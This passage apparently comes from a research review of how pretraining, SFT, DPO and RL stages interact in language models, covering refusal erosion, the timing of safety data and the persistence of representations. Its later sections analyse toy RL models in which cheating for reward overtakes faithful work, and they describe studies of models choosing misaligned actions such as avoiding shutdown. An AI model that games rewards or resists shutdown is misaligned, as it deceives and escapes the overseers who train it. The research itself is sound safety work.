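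The trace also lasted. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first stage from the last with 63% accuracy. This extra training treated all the data alike, so nothing in it reinforced the difference or pushed the model to remove it. The false cue in Lubana and colleagues' image networks survived training on clean photographs for a similar reason.

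The trace records dates only approximately. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one stage's data at the end, that stage's average moved to the "most recent" position. Training longer on a stage also moved its average in that direction. In a related experiment, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, and the probe could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time. Mixed training erased that signal completely.

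A trace that a probe can detect may have no effect on what the model does. A two-stage model could use this trace after the researchers fine-tuned it to identify which stage a string came from, and it answered correctly for 80% of new strings. They didn't find that models use the information without such training, or that it changes how they learn.

Other internal signals have been less reliable. Earlier work had linked the start of emergent misalignment to a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn around step 200 of the first round of training on bad advice, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment and didn't recur in later rounds.

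### Does an earlier lesson get in the way of a later one?

A rule learned in one stage can make a later exception hard to learn cleanly. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, taught seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to label whole numbers. In the first stage, multiples of 2 and 5 were positive and multiples of 3 were negative, but no multiples of 4 appeared. Most models extended the rule for even numbers and labelled multiples of 4 positive. The second stage taught that multiples of 4 are negative and repeated examples of all the earlier rules. Each stage had 32 examples, and the researchers averaged results over five seeds.

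Most models learned the exception, but they also began to mislabel even numbers that aren't multiples of 4. Despite the repeated examples, accuracy on those numbers fell before partly recovering. Accuracy fell less on multiples of 5, which had the same positive label, so the models weren't simply answering "negative" more often. The pattern was similar with full fine-tuning and LoRA.

Park and Choi suggest that the first stage leads a model to handle all even numbers with one shared internal component, so a change meant for some of them affects the rest. The fixed-kernel derivation predicts the same spillover without any new component, if the network already represents even numbers similarly. The main experiments also don't include a model that learned the rule and the exception together from the start. If such a model made the same mistakes, the order of training wouldn't be the cause.

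In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested whether the first data a network sees can permanently harm what it learns later. They call this primacy bias and measure it as the gap in final performance between a network that started on other data and one that started on the target data. In their image experiments, some networks first trained for 30,000 steps on random labels. All of them then trained for another 120,000 steps, three quarters of them on correct labels.

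The small networks that started with random labels ended up clearly worse than those that did not, even though they had largely forgotten the random labels by then. In large networks, this gap almost vanished. Large networks also reused fewer of the neurons that had been most active in the first phase, which suggests that they had spare neurons for the new task.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, the models saw either English text or one other kind of data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, both groups trained on the same mix of 75% English and 25% of the other data. At every size, models that started on the other data had a higher final loss on English.

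This comparison varies both the order and the amount of English data. Over all of training, the models that started on English got 87.5% English data, and the others got 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng say that training ran long enough for the models to largely converge, which would make the amount less important. But the largest model saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, little more than one byte per parameter, so more English would probably have helped it regardless of order. A test of order alone would give both groups the same data in different orders.

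Their remedy, exposure therapy, has the same problem. It replaces 30% of the training steps, from the start, with batches from a small sample of the later English data. This lowered the English loss of the billion-parameter models that had started on other data, and also their average loss on English and the other data combined. But it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, so it balanced the mixture more evenly as well as introducing English earlier.

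A chain of fine-tuning stages could also reduce plasticity by making a model's internal features less varied. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, studied this mainly in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fed the same 12,000 texts to each checkpoint and measured how evenly the model's activations vary across their d dimensions:

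effective rank = (1/d) × exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. The effective rank is 1 if all directions vary equally and 1/d if all the variation lies along one direction. Liu and colleagues also gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and recorded how well it did. The table shows one chain of four stages. The target score measures the abilities the stages were meant to teach.

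| Checkpoint | Target score | Effective rank | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| After general SFT | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics SFT | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| After code SFT | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| After safety SFT | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The models improved at their intended tasks but became worse at learning a new one. If that result holds up, four ordinary stages are enough to lower a small model's future performance by about ten points. But the table has no error bars and covers only one model family, and the text describes the target score as rising steadily even though it dips after the code stage.

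The table is also weak evidence that lower effective rank causes the loss of plasticity. Both numbers fall at every stage, but other things also change steadily as training continues, such as the distance from the starting weights, and any of them could be the cause. A better test would use the training penalty proposed by Liu and colleagues, which keeps activations from pointing in similar directions. Two models could go through the same stages, one with the penalty and one without. If the penalty kept the effective rank high and that model learned the new task better than the model without it, narrow features would be a more convincing cause.

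## Models that test the same but respond differently to further training

In Liu and colleagues' chain of four stages, the model's target score rose while its ability to learn a new task fell, so test scores can be a poor guide to how a model will respond to further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that a higher score after SFT doesn't reliably lead to a better model after reinforcement learning, partly because repeating a small set of simple examples is enough to raise the SFT score. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine pretraining runs that differed in learning rate and weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, and found that the best model after pretraining wasn't always the best after fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites results like these to argue that developers should judge a checkpoint by how good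 it can become through post-training.

More informative tests may help predict how a model will respond to further training. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models the same supervised fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens and found that each of three measurements taken before the fine-tuning predicted how the models would rank at fixing software bugs afterward. With only three models, though, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

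The models in these studies mostly had different scores before further training, so the studies don't show a difference that the tests missed. Lu et al. and Feng et al. both found such a difference, but they seem to disagree about when a developer should introduce the protective data.

### Six endings to one pretraining run

The six branches in Lu and colleagues' experiment are copies of a small OLMo-2 model that differ only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining before SFT. The safety text in one branch contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts, rather than a list of refusals. The models learned to refuse mainly from the SFT data, which included the same safety examples for every branch.

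The comparison uses refusal erosion, here the fall in a branch's refusal rate during DPO:

protection = erosion of the web-text branch − erosion of the branch in question

A branch with positive protection loses less refusal than the web-text branch. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. Lu and colleagues removed test prompts that also appeared in the safety text.

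| Harmful prompts | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Before DPO, the web branch refused 89.5% of the prompts and the safety branch 88.2%. Afterwards they refused about 57% and 64%. The web branch kept 64% of its refusals and the safety branch 73%, so the safety branch did better on both final refusal rate and persistence.

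The reinforcement learning results are more convincing because both branches learned the new task equally well. The models had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000, and a program checked the answers. Both branches went from almost no correct answers to about 59%, while the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, both reached 40% accuracy, and their refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. The safety branch therefore didn't keep more of its refusals by learning less. The DPO runs can't rule this out as clearly, because after DPO both branches preferred the better of two held-out responses only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

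The effect also appeared in a second model family. In Pythia-1B, DPO lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 25.3 points, from 84.3% to 59.0%, and the safety branch's by 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%. These branches were less well matched before DPO, but the safety branch finished higher despite starting lower. With human votes as the preference data instead of AI ratings, the OLMo branches lost less refusal overall, and the gap shrank to 2.3 points.

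The OLMo branches weren't perfectly matched either. After SFT, none differed significantly from the safety branch, but a test with three seeds per branch can miss real differences. A joint test of all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3. A value above about 3.1 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, so the branches probably did differ slightly. The differences were far larger after DPO, when the statistic was 16.4.

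### Which text protects refusals, and when it has to come

Extra pretraining of any kind may help a little. In a model that went straight from the fork to SFT and DPO, refusal fell by 37.8 points, 5.6 more than in the web branch. Neither a different selection of web text nor mathematics gave any further protection.

The branch trained on discussion of norms and values is a useful control because its text contains more refusal phrases than the safety text. It gained almost no protection overall, so training on refusal phrases late in pretraining isn't enough to protect a model. Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals grounded in safety reasoning are harder to erode.

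The synthetic educational text doesn't fit this explanation well. It has no particular connection to safety, yet after DPO the branch trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's. That branch's protection was strong on XSTest but weak on AdvBench. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something the two kinds of text share, such as an explanatory style like that of an assistant's answers, but nobody has tested this.

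Two further branches trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, DPO lowered refusal by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three sets of prompts, an average of 20.9. When it came first, DPO lowered refusal by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, an average of 35.9, so 500 million tokens of later web text were enough to remove the protection.

The protection also weakened when the final window made up a smaller share of training. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with later checkpoints, keeping the window at 500 million tokens. These figures include the overlapping test prompts, so the first is 9.1 rather than 8.2.

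| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The middle result varied by 4.5 points between seeds, so it could easily be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, both branches still refused almost every AdvBench prompt after DPO, which left little room for a difference on that set. But the safety branch didn't refuse more on the other two sets either.

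Shrinking the window at the original fork had a similar effect. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. This fits the idea that protection depends on the window's share of training. But the later checkpoints have also learned far more than the early one, and their refusals may be more persistent whatever text they were trained on last. Giving the 4-trillion-token checkpoint a window of 1%, or about 40 billion tokens, could separate the two explanations. Real midtraining stages are that large (Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens were about 1.7% of its pretraining), although few developers would fill one with safety text.

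### What the safety branch kept

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. In a separate check, it kept 13.5 points more refusal than the web branch on safe or borderline prompts, a gap at least as large as on any set of harmful prompts. When a classifier rated the answers for harmfulness, the branches differed weakly at most. So the safety text mostly preserved a general tendency to refuse, with little measured reduction in harm. In Pythia, the two branches refused harmless requests equally often after DPO, which suggests that the extra refusals are avoidable.

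The safety branch also did slightly worse on general ability, averaging 40.2% on four tests against 41.1% for the web branch. That gap was already there before DPO.

### Was the difference really hidden?

Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start. A second detector, which classifies responses by meaning instead of matching phrases, gave similar results. But both methods only label each response as a refusal or not, so the counts can hide a large difference in how close each model is to complying.

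Suppose that after SFT, the web branch refuses some prompt with probability 0.6 and the safety branch refuses it with probability 0.9. If each model does whichever is more likely, both refuse. Then suppose DPO divides the odds of refusing by three in both models. The web branch's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 0.33, so it complies. The safety branch's odds fall from 9 to 3, a probability of 0.75, so it still refuses. The models now behave differently only because the safety branch had higher odds of refusing before DPO.

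Comparing these probabilities after SFT would take little compute. If the safety branch's were higher, the difference would be an ordinary head start that refusal counts don't measure. If they were equal, the explanation would have to be how each model responds to the gradient. Under the fixed-feature model, two models with identical features could still respond differently, because equal refusal rates on harmful prompts don't show that they make the same predictions on the DPO data.

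Whether two models appear the same also depends on the test. Two of Baines and colleagues' charter models endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, even though a few contrary examples had made one of them mostly choose profit.

Lu and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for why the safety branch kept its refusals, which is that DPO changed it less than the other branch. In a comparison with a single seed, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, and their activations drifted by similar amounts. A direction in the activations that earlier research had linked to refusal didn't clearly separate the branches, so the cause remains unknown.

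### Mixing the later data into pretraining

Feng and colleagues looked for hidden differences in knowledge and skills instead of refusal. In their main experiment, they pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, trained it on music text, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. They varied only the mixing fraction λ, the share of the music text that also goes into pretraining. At λ = 0, the music text first appears in the second stage, and at λ = 1, all of it has already appeared once in pretraining.

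Two measurements matter most:

immediate loss = loss on held-out music text after stage 2

retained loss = loss on held-out music text after stage 3

In the first version, stage 2 continued until the music loss stopped improving. The immediate loss was then almost the same for every λ, but the retained loss fell steadily as λ rose. Someone testing the models just before the chemistry stage would have seen almost no benefit from the early music text.

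The models with early exposure had seen more music text in total, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model saw the music text exactly once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in stage 2. Early exposure still improved the retained loss, but it now worsened the immediate loss because less text remained for stage 2. As a result, the model with the lowest loss before the chemistry stage did not have the lowest loss after it.

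The paper says the optimum lies between the extremes. It also says the retained loss improves consistently with λ, which on its own would favour putting everything into pretraining. The two statements are compatible if the optimum balances both losses, as it would for a developer who releases the model and also expects others to fine-tune it.

The benefit persisted across different learning rates and when models were compared at the same level of chemistry skill. It also appeared with other combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data. At one billion parameters, early exposure again reduced forgetting of music. It made no noticeable difference for FLAN, an older instruction dataset, but it helped with a more modern instruction mixture. The advantage was visible after the first 6% of the last stage.

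Feng and colleagues found a related pattern in the public seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They trained the SFT version on chemistry, then measured how well it still predicted 50,000 of its SFT examples. Among examples with the same loss after SFT, it forgot unfamiliar ones, which the base model had predicted poorly, about four times as much as familiar ones. This is only a correlation, and the familiar examples may contain more ordinary language, which chemistry training would also reinforce.

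These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning in the last stage, so whether early exposure protects against DPO or reinforcement learning is an open question.

### A theory of specialized features

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analyse a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions between them. Its behaviour is easiest to follow for a single feature. Let the output be a × b × x, where a and b are weights in the two layers, and let the correct output be σx. With squared loss and inputs of typical size 1, a gradient step changes the weights by

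change in a = ηb(σ − ab)

change in b = ηa(σ − ab)

If both weights are zero, neither changes, however large the error is. If both are 0.1, with σ = 1 and η = 0.1, each weight grows by about 10% in the first step. So the feature has to exist before later training can strengthen it.

This could not happen in the linear regime, where the sensitivities stay fixed. Here the output's sensitivity to each weight depends on the other weight, so early training changes how strongly the model responds to later data. In this simple example, the early stage shapes later learning by changing the features as well as by leaving less error to correct.

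In the full model, some features are active in music, web text and chemistry, while others are active only in music. Feng and colleagues call the second kind specialized. Pretraining on web text alone never develops the specialized features, so stage 2 can lower the music loss only by adjusting features that are also active in the other subjects. Chemistry training then readjusts those shared features. Mixed pretraining begins to develop the specialized features, and stage 2 can develop them further. Chemistry inputs don't activate them, so they remain after the last stage.

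A little early exposure can be enough for a network to learn a specialized feature. The network learns its strongest features first, and weak ones may not develop before training ends. If a feature has strength β in music text, and music makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength is αβ, compared with zero if the data had no music. If β is large enough, the network will have time to learn the feature even when α is small.

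From these assumptions, Feng and colleagues prove that the model with early exposure forgets no more than the other one. The proof depends heavily on assuming that training on chemistry doesn't change the specialized features, and that stage 2 can't create a feature that is missing at the start. In a real network, however, the relevant weights are unlikely to be exactly zero, and chemistry and music texts share a great deal of language.

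The experiments don't show that such features formed. The results also fit a less specific explanation, in which the model with early exposure has less to learn in stage 2 and so makes smaller, less fragile changes. A direct test would compare how much a gradient step on chemistry text changes each model's predictions on music text. The theory implies that the change should be smaller in the model with early exposure, even when the two models have the same immediate loss.

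### Starting safety data after part of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied the question of timing to safety. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with data that excluded harmful web pages. After 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, they added versions of those pages rewritten to explain the dangers, example refusals and, in some runs, a special tag marking harmful text. A fourth model never received these interventions.

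No starting point was best in every test. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the 20% model did best. But when the researchers used the tag to steer away from continuations that seemed likely to become harmful, the 0% model usually did best. The exception was a test with attacks optimised against each model, where starting at 20% or 60% worked better.

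Feng and colleagues cite this study as evidence that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin. Its steering results mostly support that claim, but its results with ordinary sampling don't.

The study is also a weak test of timing, because an earlier start meant more safety data. The interventions covered all 600 billion tokens for the 0% model, 480 billion for the 20% model and 240 billion for the 60% model. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But if starting early has a drawback, the extra data could partly offset it and make the effect of timing look smaller than it is.

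The researchers hypothesize that a delayed start works because a model may integrate safety lessons more deeply once it has learned general language and facts, but they leave this for future work. To explain the steering results, they suggest that longer exposure teaches the model a more reliable link between the tag and harmful text. This has some support, since a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more easily using the activations of models that had started early.

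### Early or last?

Lu and colleagues appear to show that protective text has to come last, while Feng and colleagues appear to show that it should come early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave models the same training text at different times, which helps to compare the two findings. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection responds to the document in the voice of an assistant with a set of written values. They trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final phase, and a third in both.

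| Study | What varied | Amount | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Whether a block of safety text came last or just before other text | 500 million tokens, about 1% of earlier training | Refusals lost in the next stage |
| Feng and colleagues | How much of the stage 2 text was also in pretraining | Up to 300 million tokens, about 3% of pretraining in the smaller model | Loss on the same kind of text after a later stage |
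| Sam and colleagues | When safety data began; it then continued to the end | The last 40% to 100% of pretraining | Harmful answers before and after later training |
| Minder and colleagues | Whether reflections came throughout pretraining, at the end, or both | 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.5% of pretraining | Values and resistance to attacks |

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the conflict by itself, since the shares were similar in both studies. The arrangement differed more. Lu and colleagues put their safety text in one block, and in the unsuccessful order they followed it with 500 million tokens of pure web text. Feng and colleagues mixed their music text with the web text during pretraining, and in most experiments they trained the model on it again in stage 2. Feng's models with early exposure therefore usually saw the music text again shortly before the last stage. Neither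 group compared an early block with the same text spread out.

The two studies also measured different things. The music loss measures how well a model still predicts the kind of text it saw early. Lu's experiment measured refusal, which the models learned mainly in SFT, so it tested whether early safety text made a behaviour learned later more durable. There is no strong reason to expect the best timing to be the same in both cases.

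Minder and colleagues' results suggest that the best time to train on the same text depends on the behaviour. In models with three billion parameters, including reflections throughout pretraining led to better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than including them only at the end, with the risky choice 19 percentage points less common. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, including reflections only at the end worked at least as well.

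Further training then affected the two behaviours differently. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early reflections still did better on values, although every model had got worse. They had already done better before the chemistry training, so this is persistence rather than a hidden difference. Early reflections did not clearly help models resist attacks. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, which agrees with Lu's finding that early safety text does little to preserve refusals.

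The results also appear to conflict over scale, but the two studies scaled their interventions differently. Lu's effect faded in models with more pretraining, whereas the advantage of early reflections in the dilemmas grew from about 4 points to 19 when Minder and colleagues moved from 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and from 100 to 500 billion tokens. Lu's window stayed at 500 million tokens as the amount of earlier training increased, while Minder's reflections appeared in the same proportion of documents at both sizes.

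Studies of ordinary skills tend to favour introducing specialised data early. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied when the specialised data was introduced and how large its share was, and found that a higher share later didn't make up for a late start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialised data as early as possible, but warns that repeating a small dataset too much eventually hurts. For documents about AI behaviour, however, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) got most of the benefit from the last tenth of base-model training.

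Several explanations for these differences remain untested. Recent text may matter most for refusals because it has a stronger effect, which later text overwrites. Spreading text out may teach it in more contexts, making it harder to forget. The falling learning rate at the end of pretraining could also preserve what the model learns then, and Minder and colleagues mention this as a possible reason late reflections worked against jailbreaks. A good experiment would train models on the same safety texts, placed in an early block, in a final block, or evenly throughout pretraining, then give every model the same SFT and DPO and track refusals and values separately.

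Until someone does this, using such text both throughout pretraining and at its end looks like the safest choice. The model trained on the reflections both ways did well on values and jailbreaks, but it also trained on every reflection twice, so repetition may explain some of its success.

### The same answers from different computation

All of this assumes that two models can give the same answers while differing internally in ways that affect further training. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the internal differences can be large. Zhou splits a language model into early and late layers and tests whether fine-tuning's changes to the late layers still work when the early layers come from the base model.

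Take a point where the base and fine-tuned models choose different next tokens. Let Y(U, L) be the score of the fine-tuned model's token minus the score of the base model's token, with early layers from model U and late layers from model L. Write B for the base model and D for the fine-tuned one. Then

dependence = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new late layers after the new early layers, and the second is their effect after the old early layers. Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-following models, these effects were 2.44 and 0.76, so the dependence was 1.68. The late layers had a much larger effect when they followed the early layers they had trained alongside. For OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the effects on mathematics prompts were 3.28 and 3.43, so its new late layers had about the same effect after the base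 model's early layers as after its own.

Those models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled comparison. Two copies of a model learned to give exactly the same answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One copy learned from ordinary instructions, and the other from made-up codes that stood for the formats. The number of training steps and all the other settings were the same, and both copies used the right format at least 99.8% of the time. Yet dependence was higher in the copy that had learned the codes, by 5.56 for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher in all six pairs of runs. (A score difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 2.7, so these are large gaps.)

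The copies gave the same answers to different prompts. Testing both copies with the codes would presumably tell them apart, so this isn't yet a hidden difference like the one between Lu's branches. Zhou also didn't train the copies any further. If late layers that depend heavily on early ones are easier to disrupt, the copy that learned the codes should lose its formatting sooner when both copies train on the same new data. A simple experiment could test this and show whether this kind of internal difference affects what later training does.

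## Can an earlier stage change what the same later data teach?

Most training data fit more than one rule. A model that refuses every harmful request in its training data might have learned to avoid causing harm, to refuse anything that mentions weapons or fraud, or to write whatever a grader would approve of. If all three rules give the right answer on every example, the data can't determine which one the model learns. Sometimes that depends on chance, as it did for the copies of BERT that learned different shortcuts from the same sentence pairs. It could also depend on an earlier training stage, in which case the same later data would teach different rules to models with different earlier training.

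Some results that look like this are only a surviving head start, meaning that the model already followed the rule before the later stage.

### Which rule needs the smallest change

Gradient descent usually finds a solution near its starting point, so it favours rules that need only a small change to the weights. In the linear regime with squared loss, training ends at exactly the nearest weights that fit the examples.

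Suppose a training example contains two cues, A and B, and the output should be 1. With both cues present, the model's output is

output = s_A w_A + s_B w_B

If a cue is missing, its term drops out. Training can change the weights w_A and w_B but not the sensitivities s_A and s_B. Three models train on this one example:

- The fresh model starts with both weights at 0 and both sensitivities at 1. Training moves both weights to 0.5.
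- The head-start model has the same sensitivities, but an earlier stage has already raised w_A to 0.8. Its output is only 0.2 too low, so training adds 0.1 to each weight.
- The sensitive model starts with both weights at 0, but s_A is 3. Changing w_A has three times the effect, so training changes it three times as much. The weights end at 0.3 and 0.1.

| Model | A alone, before | B alone, before | A alone, after | B alone, after |
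|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head-start | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sensitive | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The head-start and sensitive models give the same outputs after training, but they learned different things from the example. The head-start model already preferred A and learned equally about both cues, while the sensitive model learned mostly about A. Before training, no test of the cues could distinguish the sensitive model from the fresh one.

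A network can have such a sensitivity without it affecting the output. In Feng and colleagues' two-layer model, the output is a × b × x, so when b is 0 the output is 0, whatever the value of a. But the same change in b changes the output three times as much when a is 3 as when a is 1.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the earlier stages also determine which strategies it tries and how often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, studies this in a setting where the model makes a single choice among a few options.

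Each option i has a score θᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ)

If option i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is R = Σ pⱼ rⱼ. The exact policy gradient changes each score in proportion to how much that score affects R. Raising θᵢ increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on R gives

rate of change of θᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

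An option's score therefore rises if the option does better than average, and it rises faster if the model already chooses that option often.

Now take two options, A and B, that earn the same reward r. The logarithm of p_A/p_B equals θ_A − θ_B, so

rate of change of ln(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(r − R)

If A starts out more likely than B and some third option earns less, both factors are positive and A's lead over B grows. Geodesic credits *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) with the first proof of this.

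For a numerical case, let A and B earn 1 and let C, a failed attempt, earn 0. The model starts by choosing A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%, so the average reward is 0.3. The scores then change at these rates:

- A: 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14
- B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07
- C: 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21

A's score rises twice as fast as B's, although the two are equally good. Following the equations further gives this table:

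| Success rate | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 75.1% | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14.2 |

B gains at first because it beats C. Later it loses ground to A, and with enough training it almost disappears.

A second copy that starts with B at 20% and A at 10% ends up using B 92.5% of the time. Both copies succeed equally often throughout, so their reward curves would look the same, but the difference in how often they use A grows from 10 percentage points to 86.

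SFT would erase this difference. If half of the example answers use A and half use B, each option's score changes at a rate equal to its share of the data minus its current probability, so both copies end at 50% wherever they started. Reinforcement learning enlarges the difference because the reward penalises only C and does not favour A or B. The difference is still a head start, since a test before training would show it.

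Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. Geodesic simulated this with A and B equally likely at the start, and the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. Small batches and high learning rates widened the spread. Two runs from the same checkpoint can therefore end up with different strategies by chance.

### When one strategy earns more

A head start is much less durable when the strategies earn different rewards. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can do its tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the reward. If the model starts at 20% faithful work, 5% cheating and 75% failure, the average reward is 0.21. Faithful work initially pulls ahead, because its score rises at a rate of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.21) = 0.118, while the score for cheating rises at only 0.05 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.040.

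Once the model works faithfully 95% of the time and cheats 4% of the time, the average reward is 0.80. Faithful work earns the average, so its score stops rising. Cheating still earns 0.2 more than average, so its score keeps rising until cheating replaces faithful work. In this setup, training on the exact gradient always ends at the option with the highest reward. A good start delays that outcome, which may be enough if the developer stops training early.

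Earlier training can have a more lasting effect on things that don't affect the reward, which may include the model's reasons for acting. Geodesic represents a model as a mixture of "cognitive patterns". An aligned pattern and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often on the training tasks but behave differently elsewhere. The mathematics is then the same as for A and B, so whichever pattern is more likely at the start takes over. Runs with different starting mixtures look identical during training and behave differently only on new tasks.

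*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* deliberately built language models of this kind. SFT gave one model two characters, Alice and Bob, each suited to one of two question sets with identical underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's set raised accuracy there but reduced it to 0% on Alice's set, and the model came to act as Bob almost every time.

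SFT changed what the later training taught. Rewarding correct answers to a set of questions wouldn't normally make a model fail the same questions elsewhere, but it did here because SFT had linked the ability to answer with one character or the other. The researchers designed the starting model to have this flaw, so the result shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training.

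Language models also differ from the toy model, which gives every option its own score, because training a network on one answer also changes the scores of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models in which an answer's probability still changes in proportion to its current value, but the change also depends on the rewards of all the sampled answers, weighted by how similar they are to that answer under the kernel. So two models could use strategy A equally often and still learn different strategies from the same rewards, because rewarding A affects the scores of different answers in each model.

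Geodesic says its toy models don't prove anything about language models, and it proposes a test. An SFT stage would give copies of a model some harmless habit that the reward ignores, such as calling bugs in code "goblins" in their reasoning. The habit would be more frequent in some copies than in others, and every copy would then go through the same reinforcement learning. If a habit present in 60% of answers rose to 95% and one present in 40% fell to 5%, reinforcement learning would be amplifying the initial difference. If both rates stayed the same, it would only be preserving that difference.

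### Text about how AIs behave

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model later behaves as an assistant. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on only the ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, about 1% of the data was added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

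The main test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action would serve many different goals an AI might have, for example by letting it avoid being shut down. Some questions were based on the same articles as the synthetic documents, while the rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before it had any assistant training.

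| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model with aligned documents on 9%. The gap had been 36 points and was now 25. (The prompts before and after weren't identical, so this comparison is rough.)

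With the aligned documents, the models already had the preference before SFT, and the later stages narrowed the gap without removing it. The later data also contained little that would change this preference, since its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, not AIs that deceive people or seek power.

The model trained on misaligned documents began with the highest rate of misaligned choices, but after the same SFT and DPO, its rate was lower than the ordinary model's. A head start can't explain this reversal. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier for later training to target, which would mean that this model learned more from the same safety data.

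Even so, the documents may not have changed how the model responds to training, since a difference between two models can reverse when their leftover errors differ, even if their features are fixed. The error bars also come from varying the prompts, not from repeating the training runs. Other ways of adding misaligned documents did lead to more misalignment after SFT and DPO.

### The same documents in a larger pipeline

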